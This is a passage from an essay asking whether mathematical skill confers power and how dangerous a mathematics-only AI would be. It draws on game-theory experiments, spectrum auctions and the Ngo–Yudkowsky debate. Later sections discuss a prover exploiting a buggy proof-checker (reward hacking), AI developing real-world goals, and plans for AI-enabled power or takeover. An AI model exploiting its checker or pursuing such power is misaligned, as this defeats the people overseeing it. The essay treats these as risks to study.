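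Ahmed Chalabi's skill at persuading Americans did not carry over to Iraqi voters. He became a deputy prime minister in 2005, but in that December's election his list received less than 1 percent of the vote and no seats.

### Why a list of names proves little

This list could easily be longer. Éamon de Valera, who led Ireland for two decades, had taught mathematics, and Alberto Fujimori of Peru had a master's degree in it. But to calculate a base rate, we would need to know how many mathematicians could have been on the list, and ideally how many tried. Dan lost two races for mayor of Bucharest before he won, but nobody keeps a list of mathematicians who ran for office and never won.

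The Olympiad is useful evidence because we know how many people competed. Agarwal and Gaule counted 4,710 contestants between 1981 and 2000, including Dan. The world gets very roughly 40 new national leaders a year, and about 125 million people were born each year when these contestants were, so about one person in 3 million becomes a leader. If Dan is the only contestant to have led a country, the contestants' rate is one in 4,710, which is more than 600 times as high.

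This evidence that mathematical talent leads to power depends on a single person, so the true multiple could easily be as low as 15 or as high as several thousand. Contestants also had other advantages over the general population. Small countries send as many contestants as large ones, and a person from a small country has a much better chance of leading it. Most contestants were also men with a good education, like most leaders. Finally, we are looking at this group because Dan won. Among a thousand groups of 4,710 random people, one or two would include a national leader by luck.

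There seems to be no sound dataset on how many of the world's leaders are mathematicians, but lawyers in the US Congress offer a rough comparison. The legal scholar Nick Robinson found that lawyers held nearly 80 percent of its seats in the mid-nineteenth century and slightly under 40 percent in 2015. About one American adult in 200 is a lawyer, so lawyers' share of seats is still around 75 times their share of the adult population.

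If about 40,000 Americans have doctorates in mathematics, their proportional share of the 535 seats in Congress would be less than a tenth of one seat. Jerry McNerney, a Californian with such a doctorate, served from 2007 to 2023, which gave mathematicians about 12 times that share. Congress seems to have had no member with one since he retired.

The figure for lawyers is far more reliable because it is based on about 200 people, but it doesn't show that legal skill makes people powerful. Lawyers can meet clients and donors through their work, and those who lose an election can usually go back to practicing law. A mathematician who spends ten years in politics may find it much harder to return to research.

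## Whether mathematical skill makes people better strategists

Nicușor Dan had trouble forming a government partly because he misjudged how other politicians would respond to him. Economists have had people play simple games for money to study how well they predict their opponents. These games have exact mathematical solutions, so they are a good place to look for evidence that mathematical skill carries over to dealing with people.

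### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In one game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the average is 30, the winning guess is 20. Nobody should name more than 66.7, because the average can't exceed 100. If everyone realizes this, nobody should name more than 44.4, and repeating the argument lowers this limit to 0. Everyone naming 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. But 0 is a good guess only if the other players reason this way too.

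Most people take only one or two steps of reasoning. A player who expects the others to choose at random, and average 50, picks 33. One who expects the others to pick 33 will pick 22, and the next step is 15. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares contests that two newspapers and a science magazine ran in 1997.

| Publication | Entrants | Average guess | Winning number |
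|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times (Britain) | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 |
| Expansión (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| Spektrum der Wissenschaft (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

In all three, guesses clustered around 33, 22 and the bottom of the range. A German reader who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 missed by 14.7, not much better than a reader who reasoned only one step ahead, guessed 33.3 and missed by 18.6. A reader who stopped after three steps and guessed 14.8 would almost have won.

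Nagel and colleagues also collected guesses from 146 game theorists, economists and students of game theory. They estimate that 55 percent of this group reasoned all the way to the equilibrium, compared with 27 percent of newspaper readers and none of 86 undergraduates in a laboratory. The theorists were mostly playing one another, so low guesses made sense, and we can't tell how they would have done against the public.

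The comments that German readers sent in are better evidence. Nagel and colleagues picked 50 readers who had described the whole chain of reasoning down to 0. Of these, 21 named 0 or 1. The other 29 guessed higher because they doubted everyone else would follow the chain, but most still stayed below 10. The average for all 50 was 6, less than half the winning number, so although they understood the game better than most entrants, they overestimated how many others understood it.

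Trying the game on other people was more useful. Twenty-one German readers said they had first run their own contest among friends, relatives or school classes. Half of them guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14 percent of all entrants. All three winning numbers fell in that range. One reader ran an online trial with 150 people, in which the winning number was 14.81, and then entered 14.2 and narrowly lost. These readers were probably keener than most, so the trials may not fully explain their better guesses. One school class in Göttingen discovered the chain of reasoning in its mathematics lessons. After a pupil argued that the magazine's readers were quite sophisticated, the class sent in 0.0228623.

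A mathematics-only AI could easily prove that 0 is the equilibrium, but it would have no reason to guess 15. Even systems trained on a great deal of writing about people can guess too close to the equilibrium. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that larger language models guess lower than smaller ones, and that beyond a certain size they move toward the equilibrium and away from how people play.

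### Do abler people win more?

Burnham, Cesarini and colleagues (2009) found in *Higher cognitive ability is associated with lower entries in a p-beauty contest* that people with higher cognitive ability guess closer to 0. This shows that they take more steps of reasoning, but a lower guess often loses.

Gill and Prowse (2015), in *Cognitive ability, character skills, and learning to play equilibrium*, also measured what people earned. They gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a 60-question test of reasoning about visual patterns. The students then played ten rounds of a guessing game in fixed groups of three. In each round, whoever guessed closest to 70 percent of their group's average guess won $6. Students who had scored in the top half on the test did no better than the rest in the first round, but over all ten rounds they earned $3.56 more than the lower-scoring students in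 their groups. Players earned $20 on average.

In those mixed groups, the average guesses of higher and lower scorers differed by only 0.4. The higher scorers won more because they chose better numbers for each round, and their advantage grew as they saw what the others did. They also took more steps when they knew their opponents had scored well, while the lower scorers did not adjust. So general reasoning ability seems to help people learn about opponents, at least when they face the same ones repeatedly and see the result each time.

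Among 270 of the students who answered questions about their personality, the more agreeable and emotionally stable ones also earned more, although test scores mattered about 75 percent more than these traits. Gill, Knepper and colleagues (2024), in *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior*, gave 141 students a reasoning test and a test of judgment in awkward situations at work. Students who reasoned better named 0 more often, but students with better judgment named it less often.

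The benefit of ability may also depend on how hard the problem is. *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making* reports on 230 people who played several kinds of games. Those who were good at resisting tempting wrong answers chose the equilibrium more often than the others in games that needed two steps of reasoning (66 percent against 50 percent), but slightly less often in games that needed three (20 percent against 25 percent).

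None of these tests measures the ability to find proofs, and nearly all the evidence on earnings comes from students. Professional mathematicians might do better or worse.

### Chess masters and the centipede game

Chess masters spend years calculating what opponents will do, so they should be among the people most likely to carry an exact skill over to a new game. Two groups of economists tested them on the centipede game and got opposite results. In the game, two players take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. The table shows what each player receives if the game stops at each turn.

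| Turn | Who decides | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Second player | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | First player | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Second player | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | First player | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Second player | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

At turn 6 the second player gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so they should stop. The first player can foresee this, so they should stop at turn 5 and take $64 rather than $32. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies at every earlier turn, so the first player should stop immediately and take $4. Two players who follow this reasoning get $5 between them, while two who never stop get $320.

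*Field centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) reports a field experiment in which 69 percent of chess players, including every grandmaster, stopped the centipede game immediately. Students also came close to the theoretical solution when they played against chess players in a laboratory. This looked like good evidence that expert reasoners follow the theory, and that others do so when they expect to face an expert.

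In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) then ran nearly the same experiment with 206 players at two American tournaments. Of the first players, 3.9 percent stopped immediately, and none of the 16 grandmasters did. Those who passed ended up with $44.85 on average, about 11 times what they would have got by stopping.

Levitt and colleagues also tested whether their players could reason backward. In their second game, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 10 controls the game, because they can then reach 20, 30 and so on up to 100, whatever the opponent does. In 57 percent of games, someone took control at 10 and kept it. When the players could add any number from 1 to 10, the totals to aim for became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and someone took control at the first opportunity in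 only 13 percent of games. The reasoning is the same in both versions, but the answer is harder to spot in the second because the totals are not round numbers.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them could have stopped the centipede game at the first turn, and all ten passed. So they could probably work out the textbook solution but expected their opponents to cooperate. One grandmaster said he would continue because his opponent was a friend he could trust, and his game went to the end.

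Nobody has fully explained why the two experiments disagree. Levitt and colleagues point out that chess players often cooperate at tournaments, for instance by agreeing on a draw in advance, but the players in the earlier experiment presumably did that too. The two groups may have had different expectations about their opponents, in which case both could have played sensibly. Let *q* be the chance that the second player passes at turn 2. A first player who passes once and then stops at turn 3 can expect

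$$2(1-q) + 16q = 2 + 14q$$

dollars. This is more than $4 whenever *q* is above 1/7. Stopping immediately therefore makes sense only against someone who is very likely to stop at the next turn. In the later experiment, about 90 percent of second players passed.

Chess skill also helps little in the guessing game. In *Chess players' performance beyond 64 squares*, Bühren and Frank report a contest with over 6,000 chess players, from amateurs to the world's best. Grandmasters behaved much like other people, even when they played only against opponents of about their own strength.

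### Transfer from chess and mathematics to other skills

Psychologists call it transfer when practice at one skill improves another, and they rarely find much of it between dissimilar skills. Chess masters can rebuild a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed that this advantage largely disappears when the pieces stand on random squares. The masters had learned thousands of patterns, which don't help them remember anything else.

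In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons for children. Children who took the lessons did about a third of a standard deviation better on school and cognitive tests than those who didn't. But few of the studies gave the other children another new activity, so some of the gain may have come from extra attention or excitement. A trial in England randomly assigned 100 primary schools to offer chess lessons or not, and found no effect on mathematics scores a year after the lessons ended.

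Mathematics lessons have a similar record. In 1924, the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported on more than 8,000 American high-school students who had taken reasoning tests a year apart. Their choice of subjects, including geometry, made little difference to how much they improved. More recently, Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis found that English students who took advanced mathematics for a year became better at rejecting certain invalid arguments than students of English literature did. That is transfer, but to formal logic, which is very close to mathematics. There seem to be no good trials of whether studying mathematics makes people better at bargaining or at predicting a rival.

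### Autistic traits among mathematicians

Some people say mathematicians lack influence because they are bad at understanding others. The best-known evidence comes from a questionnaire that the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues published in 2001, with 50 statements about social life, communication, attention and interests. Autistic adults scored about 36 on average and other adults about 16. Among 840 Cambridge students, mathematics students scored highest, at around 21, and 16 winners of a British mathematical olympiad averaged around 24.

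Baron-Cohen and colleagues later asked Cambridge students whether they had an autism diagnosis. Seven of 378 mathematics students said yes, compared with one of 414 students in subjects such as medicine and law. The difference is partly because more of the mathematics students were men, and doctors diagnose autism more often in men. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that autism was three to seven times as common among the mathematics students.

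This is some evidence of a link, but it rests on eight people's self-reports, and students in one subject may be more willing than others to seek or mention a diagnosis. On the questionnaire, people can score points by saying that they are fascinated by numbers or often notice patterns, so a mathematician could score above average without finding other people difficult. Even if the self-reports are accurate, 98 percent of the mathematics students had no diagnosis.

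The questionnaire also relies on how people describe themselves and doesn't test how well they can predict or persuade others. Someone who dislikes parties may still be excellent at predicting what a competitor will do. These findings might help explain why some mathematicians avoid careers that require a lot of socializing, but they are weak evidence that mathematicians are poor strategists.

### Spectrum auctions

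Governments' sales of radio frequencies are the strongest evidence that formal strategic knowledge can have large practical effects. In 1993, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction licenses for new mobile phone services. A company that won the Los Angeles license might also want the one for San Diego, because it could then serve customers traveling between the two cities. If the FCC sold the licenses one at a time, a company bidding for the first would have to guess what the second would cost.

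Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, economists with first degrees in mathematics, were advising the telephone company Pacific Bell. They proposed selling all the licenses at once over many rounds, so that bidders could watch the prices and change their plans. Preston McAfee, who was advising another company, independently proposed something similar. Bidders might all wait to see what the others did, so Milgrom and Wilson added a rule that a bidder who wasn't active enough in one round would lose the right to bid for as much in later ones.

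The FCC adopted the design, and its first large sale of mobile phone licenses raised about $7 billion by March 1995. Other countries copied the design, and Milgrom and Wilson shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in economics. Their work accounts for at most part of the $7 billion, because Congress had already ordered an auction and any reasonable design would have raised a good part of the money. But a bad design can be very costly. In 1990, New Zealand used sealed bids and charged each winner only the second-highest bid. In theory, this encourages everyone to bid what a license is worth to them. But the government set no minimum price and some licenses attracted few bidders, so one company that bid NZ$100,000 paid only NZ$6.

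Bidders also found ways around the American rules, and one good strategy took no mathematics. In an auction that began in 1996, U.S. West wanted the license for Rochester, Minnesota, which was number 378 on the FCC's list. A smaller company, McLeod, kept bidding against it. U.S. West then bid for licenses in Iowa that McLeod had been winning, and made the last three digits of those bids 378. McLeod understood the threat and gave up on Rochester.

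In 2000, Britain's auction of mobile phone licenses raised about €650 per inhabitant, while Switzerland's raised about €20. Investors had become less enthusiastic about telephone companies between the two sales, but Switzerland also ended up with only as many bidders as licenses. Paul Klemperer, an economist who helped design the British auction, concluded that attracting enough bidders and preventing collusion matter most in designing an auction, and that elementary economics usually helps more with both than advanced theory does.

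These economists had a large effect because they wrote the auction rules, and the government had the legal authority to enforce them. They didn't need to predict what every bidder would do if they could make bad behavior unprofitable. The US Treasury kept the money, and the FCC could have rejected their design.

Theorists have also helped players win. In 2006, Milgrom and other economists advised SpectrumCo, a group of mainly cable television companies, in another FCC auction. By the economists' own estimate, SpectrumCo paid about a third less than its established competitors for similar coverage. They had an interest in making their advice look good, but the result is still impressive. The setting also suited them, because the rules were in writing, the bids were public and the other bidders were professionals spending billions of dollars.

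### When formal strategic knowledge helps

Most conflicts have no set rules, and game theorists have no clear advantage in predicting them. Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) found that 21 game theorists forecast decisions in real conflicts better than people using unaided judgment, but worse than groups who acted out the conflicts. His *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting* (2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts, including five from earlier research. The game theorists were right 31 percent of the time and students using unaided judgment 32 percent. Forecasts from role-playing were right 62 percent of the time, so, as in the guessing game, seeing what people did was more useful than reasoning about what they should do.

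Formal methods do much better in games where one player's loss is the other's gain, the kind that von Neumann's minimax theorem covers. In January 2017, a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player poker over 120,000 hands. It learned most of its strategy by playing against itself, without records of human games.

Training a program only on games against itself is less reliable when players can also gain by cooperating. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. In 2021, researchers at Facebook trained a program this way to play a version without conversation. It developed a style that fitted badly with programs that had learned from human games. Its strategy might have been excellent among copies of itself, but a player who wants allies has to know what the others regard as a friendly move.

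A mathematics-only AI could therefore be a valuable strategist for a sponsor who can describe the whole game to it, including what each outcome is worth. This would be easiest in an auction or in poker, where the rules already exist and the prizes are in money. In a dispute like the one over Romania's government, someone would first have to do most of the difficult work themselves, by finding out what each party leader wanted and whom each would refuse to work with.

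## What human mathematicians have that a mathematics-only AI would lack

Turing, Wohlstetter and Simons all did much besides mathematics. Turing wrote to the prime minister to ask for typists, Wohlstetter gave around ninety briefings, and Simons hired talented people and got them to work together. A system that only produced proofs could do none of this, so their successes may lead us to overestimate how dangerous it would be. The table lists five things that every mathematician has and such a system would lack.

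| What mathematicians have | How it helped one of them | Who could supply it for a mathematics-only AI |
|---|---|---|
| A model of people | Rejewski guessed that lazy operators would choose keys such as aaa | Staff who study the enemy's habits |
| Motives outside mathematics | Thorp wanted to beat the casinos, and later the market | The owner |
| A body | Thorp could sit at a blackjack table and watch the cards | Staff and listening stations |
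| Legal standing | Simons could own a company and sign contracts | The owner |
| Colleagues | Welchman added the diagonal board to Turing's bombe | Other experts, or more copies of the system |

Some of these are easy to replace. An owner can sign the contracts, for example. Motives are harder to replace, because a mathematician who wants something may notice a useful problem that nobody has mentioned, as Blackett did with the size of convoys. But a mathematician with motives can also refuse to help. Grothendieck, for example, left his institute over its military funding. The owner of a theorem-prover would not have to worry about such a refusal.

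### A theorem-prover in Warsaw

If the Polish Cipher Bureau had owned a superhuman theorem-prover in 1932, someone would first have had to describe the Enigma machine to it. Rejewski could then have given it his six equations and the openings of a day's messages, which radio operators had to intercept. With these, the prover might have found the wheel wiring without the stolen plugboard settings that Rejewski needed.

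Rejewski had wrongly assumed that the keyboard connected to the wheels in the same order as on the commercial Enigma. Given that assumption, even the best possible prover could only have proved that no wiring fitted the messages. It would have had no basis for singling out the keyboard order from everything else he had told it. Rejewski could have asked it to treat the order as unknown, but only once he had thought of doubting it. With a prover, the Poles could have done without a spy and a lucky guess, but they would still have needed Rejewski or someone like him to question the assumption.

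The bureau would also have needed the factory that built copies of the machine and the clerks who deciphered messages on them. Turning a result into a working instrument may still be slow today. In *No Fixed Frame Is Enough*, Spivack describes how the mathematician Terence Tao divides mathematical work into generating a proof, verifying it, and digesting it, which means understanding it well enough to explain it and build on it. Tao thinks AI has greatly sped up the first two but barely changed the third. Slow digestion would matter less for codebreaking, since a method that decrypts messages is useful even if nobody understands why it works. But the owner would have to ask for the method itself, because a mathematician can sometimes prove that a fast method exists without finding one.

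Polish commanders would then have had to act on the messages, and in 1939 their army was too weak to save the country even with that intelligence. The state would have kept any benefit from the decrypts, as it did in reality, but would not have had to pay the prover a salary.

### What theorem-proving draws on

People disagree most about the first row of the table. A system with no data about people would start without a model of them, but it might have general abilities that let it form one quickly if it got some data. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, debated this in written conversations in September 2021. Ngo thought developers could train a system to prove theorems far better than any human without giving it goals in the real world. Yudkowsky replied that people who expect this don't know how much proving theorems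 has in common with other tasks. He said humans prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they apply to stone tools and to each other, so a system that learned to prove theorems might also become able to make tools and manipulate people.

He compared this to training a system to drive red cars. The system may never drive a blue car, but whatever makes it good at driving red ones will make it almost as good at driving blue ones.

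A commenter on the published debate objected that we could hardly have observed anything else in humans. Evolution did not select people for proving theorems, so they have to do it with abilities that evolved for other purposes. A system with a different design might not need those abilities to prove theorems.

Human mathematicians use general abilities, but this is only weak evidence that any strong theorem-prover needs them. We would certainly see it if general abilities were necessary, but we would almost certainly see it (say with a 95 percent chance) even if a specialized design would also work, because there was no selection pressure for that design. The observation therefore multiplies the odds that general abilities are necessary by only 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. On Turing's scale for scoring evidence, that is 0.2 decibans, about an eighth of what his codebreakers got from a single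 pair of matching letters.

Yudkowsky's better argument is that humans can do mathematics at all. If proving theorems had nothing in common with making tools, a brain that evolved to make tools could hardly have produced modern mathematics. But this only means that general abilities are enough for mathematics, not that training on mathematics would produce them. People also use general abilities to do arithmetic, yet a pocket calculator does it without any. In human experiments, skill at chess or mathematics has rarely carried over to other tasks. That is only slightly reassuring, because a person learns mathematics with a brain that already has general abilities, while an AI would have to develop all its abilities in training.

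Ngo gave several reasons to think humans are a misleading example. Natural selection shaped people to survive in a dangerous world and did very little to make them good at science, so he expected it to be easier to build a system as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world. Genes also can't pass on much of what parents know, so each person has to learn about the world from scratch. Ngo thought this limit had made people better at new tasks and more inclined to pursue goals, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was part of why humans generalize so well. Developers can train a neural network without that limit.

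Ngo also doubted that a system would develop self-awareness or a long memory unless its training rewarded them. Yudkowsky offered a language model called Transformer-XL as a counterexample. As he remembered it, its developers trained it on sequences of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it could then handle about 4,000. Ngo did not find this tenfold increase surprising, but it does suggest that a system may be able to do things its training left out.

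Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two abilities share will overestimate how easily developers can separate them. Ngo said that people who don't know how abilities work will lump together the ones that happen to occur together in humans. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any conscious being could both see and hear. Neither had a way to measure which bias was larger.

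Yudkowsky conceded that it might be much easier to build a superhuman theorem-prover that was not "agentic", meaning that it did not pursue goals of its own. Human mathematics involves a lot of goals, he said, because people prove one theorem in order to prove another, so a system would need something to direct its search. But a fairly simple outer program, like the one in the game-playing system AlphaZero, could do this in combination with a network that recognizes promising steps. The program might be powerful enough without being able to think about itself. He still said he would not know how to build such a theorem-prover without killing everybody. He thought a system with the general intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

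AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, is close to the design he described. DeepMind trained a small language model from scratch on about 100 million computer-generated geometry examples. The model suggests points to add to a diagram, and an ordinary program works out what follows. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, about as many as an average gold medalist would. The training data contained nothing about people, and there is no sign that the system learned anything about them. But olympiad geometry is a small and unusually tidy part of mathematics, and the same design may not be enough for research.

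A comment on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, puts good theorem-proving "a hair's breadth away from full AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can). Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude doesn't settle whether this is right, because Claude also learned from other material, and we can't tell how much of its general ability came from mathematics.

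### Keeping the world out of the training data

Even a system with general abilities would need some reason to use them outside mathematics. A commenter on *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* argues that training an AI on mathematics in general would probably not give it goals about the real world. The commenter thinks it could develop such goals if the mathematics were very narrow and came from real-world data, or if the AI were studying itself.

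Sponsors pay for problems that come from real-world data, such as intercepted messages, stock prices and auction bids. Training the system on these problems would make it more useful but less isolated from the world. Yudkowsky thought science was more dangerous than mathematics for a similar reason. A system that did science would have to model the world, because scientists have to form hypotheses about it and often have to plan experiments.

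He and Ngo also agreed that it helps if a computer can check the answers, since the system then has no human judges to please. It can do better only by finding valid proofs, unless the proof-checker has a bug. In that case, training could reward the system for exploiting the bug, and the system would learn something about the software it runs on.

### A plan to save the world with proofs

Yudkowsky told Ngo that if someone could save the world just by producing a proof, this would immediately become the obvious research to pursue. He was talking about what he calls a pivotal act, and *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes the definition as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". In the debate, it meant stopping everyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. As an example, he imagined aliens who promise to hand over a safe superintelligence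 in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He needed the aliens because he didn't know of any theorem whose proof would save the world without them.

In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a reader asked Yudkowsky, Ngo and others whether the problem of making AI safe could itself be a theorem for a machine to prove. The answer was that people who could state such a theorem would already have solved most of the problem. It is easy to define a program that always chooses the action with the best result, but someone still has to describe what each action would lead to and how good that would be, just as someone had to supply the values of the two targets in von Neumann's game.

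*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to devise a plan that does not need the aliens. According to LessWrong's page on *Pivotal Acts*, azsantosk published it in April 2022. The owners of a theorem-prover would first use it to make at least $100 billion. They would then set up an intelligence agency to find dangerous AI research, get governments to ban such research, and help enforce the ban. People would carry out most of the plan. Its author called it stupid, to encourage others to improve it.

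| Stage | What the prover would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Make money | Solve problems that someone has stated formally | Find the problems, supply data and capital, and trade or build products |
| Gather intelligence | Attack ciphers and look for flaws in software | Hire staff, collect messages, and decide whom to watch |
| Win support for a ban | Very little | Persuade governments and international organizations |
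| Enforce the ban | Very little | Inspect laboratories and control the sale of powerful computers |

The essay puts the annual budgets of the US National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years. Renaissance's Medallion fund, which makes about $6.6 billion a year, would need about 15 years to make that much. A prover might find better opportunities in chemistry or materials science, but someone would have to know both the mathematics and the industry well enough to ask for the right proof. The author thought almost nobody was looking for such uses, partly because there was no machine to try them on, and suggested preparing the questions in advance.

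The author admitted thinking much less about how to stop the research, which is where the prover would help least. The essay suggests building up the agency's moral authority and perhaps selling the most powerful computer hardware only to closely monitored cloud companies. The intelligence-gathering might make this harder, because a private agency that broke into other people's computers would be committing crimes in most countries, and governments that found out would have good reason not to trust it.

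One commenter objected that this was really two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. Plenty of clever people were already trying to get rich with AI, and the commenter thought a billionaire or a government was more likely than the author's own community to fund the second plan. The author agreed and noted that a rich backer could start at once. But the plan would then need the prover only for ciphers and software flaws.

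Another commenter warned that many people would try to steal a machine that had made $100 billion. The author replied that the owners could keep it offline in something like a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, so that probably only a state could steal it. This is only slightly reassuring, because states would have the most use for the machine.

The author imagined a community of people worried about AI using a strong prover, but the company that owns Claude is itself building advanced AI. It might not want to pay for an agency to restrict its own research.

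Yudkowsky suggested a useful test for proposals like this in "Shah and Yudkowsky", a later debate with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. When people propose a modest job for an AI, he asks why they don't start on it now with humans. If AI help with literature reviews were enough to save the world, he said, people should already be trying to spend at least $50 million on them. People could likewise start an agency today to watch AI research, and the fact that they haven't suggests that the main obstacle isn't a lack of mathematics. But the test doesn't work for a cipher that everyone has tried and failed to break, because hiring more people might never be enough.

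### A harmless system with a powerful owner

Shah suggested that a system would be safer if it only stated plans and left people to carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that this would not help much if the plans were powerful enough to save the world, and that if they were too weak to have large effects, the system might as well be a rock.

A system that can't act on its own can still give its owner a great deal of power. The bombe, Bletchley's codebreaking machine, had no goals and no model of people, so nobody there had to worry about what it might decide to do. Yet its results helped Britain steer convoys around submarines.

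The bombe was easy to supervise because it only output possible Enigma settings, which someone then tested by hand. Yudkowsky was more worried about a plan for building microscopic machines, with so many instructions that no human could check what they were all for. A theorem-prover's work would fall somewhere in between. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but this doesn't show what will happen when people use the result.

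The owner may also want to do harm. Shah summarized Ngo as saying that narrow AI systems could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. Ngo rejected this, saying that plenty of people would be willing to use such systems in ways that could destroy the world. Keeping a system ignorant of people, as in the STEM AI proposal, may limit what it does on its own, but its owner could still use it to do harm.

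How much power the AI's owner gained would depend on what they already had. Suppose a mathematics-only AI found a fast way to break a widely used cipher. The NSA could use the method almost immediately, because the agency already collects huge numbers of messages, employs people to read them and reports to officials who can act on them. A retired schoolteacher with the same method would have hardly any messages to read. The teacher could sell or publish the method, and publishing it could cause enormous damage, but the teacher would have little say in what happened next.

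## What AI systems have that no mathematician had

The human record could also lead readers to underestimate how dangerous a mathematics-only AI would be. An AI's owner can run many copies of it at once, whereas Britain could not copy Turing. Every mathematician in the record also needed sleep and had to learn the subject from the beginning. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that no human had been able to prove.

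### A million copies of one mathematician

In the bell-curve model, someone four standard deviations above average in ability had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of great power. To safely predict that about a hundred out of a million copies of an equally able AI would become powerful, we would need each copy's chance to be independent of the others'.

Suppose a mathematician needs both a gift for dealing with people and a lucky opportunity to become powerful, and that one in 100 has each. Among a million different mathematicians, 10,000 have the gift, and 100 of those also get the opportunity. If one mathematician chosen at random were instead copied a million times, there would be a 99 percent chance that the original lacked the gift, in which case no copy would succeed. There would be a 1 percent chance that the original had it, in which case about 10,000 copies would succeed, if the world has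 room for that many powerful people. The average number of successes is still 100, but the most likely number is zero. A mathematics-only AI would certainly lack the gift, so none of its copies would succeed.

Copies of Bletchley's bombe had the same strength and weakness. Turing estimated that one bombe, testing three wheel orders at a time, needed almost two days to test all 336. With 112 bombes, the codebreakers could have tested them all in 25 minutes. But every bombe would have used the same crib, the codebreakers' guess at the German text. If that guess had been wrong, all 112 would have failed, and adding more would not have helped.

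Copying AI systems is more useful when their owner can choose which one to copy. An owner who tries 100 systems and finds one that is unusually good at spotting useful problems can run a million copies of it.

Copies can also fail together within mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000, so the papers covered about 9 percent of them. If each attempt had an independent 9 percent chance of success, ten attempts at every problem would solve about 60 percent of them, and 50 attempts would solve nearly all. If most of the other problems are beyond the model, extra attempts would add very little. We can't tell which is true from the success rate alone. A month earlier, OpenAI had set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries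 a million-dollar prize. They solved one, but another, P versus NP, is still open.

### Speed and price

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents took part, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), and they finished 88 hours after the first ones started. If they all ran the whole time, they did about a hundred years of continuous work. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check.

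This isn't a clean comparison with human speed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge for almost a year, and that they used AI models heavily and had a breakthrough in mid-August. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Even a rumor helps a mathematician, because it suggests that a problem is worth the effort.

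Ordinary cases also show a large gain in speed. In 2025 four mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems, taking a new one every day or two. It slightly improved on the best known answer for 23 of them and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. One of the four, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert in the right field could have reached any one of these results in a few months.

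AI has also made it cheap to attempt research problems. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that a Claude model found the core of a major result with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says its average October result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chat service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. In *Mathematicians need to act*, the mathematician tasmin gives a second-hand figure of $2,000 for ten earlier OpenAI results, but does not make clear whether this is the price of each or of all ten. For Navier–Stokes, however, ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), a brief news summary, gives a cost in the millions of dollars, which would be more than the $1 million prize.

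| Work | Reported effort | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm | 14 million tokens of output | $1,000, at the rate Leech and colleagues use |
| Average OpenAI result, October 2026 | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro | $100 to $1,000 |
| Ten earlier OpenAI results | Not given | $2,000, for each or for all |
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 agents for up to 88 hours | Millions of dollars |

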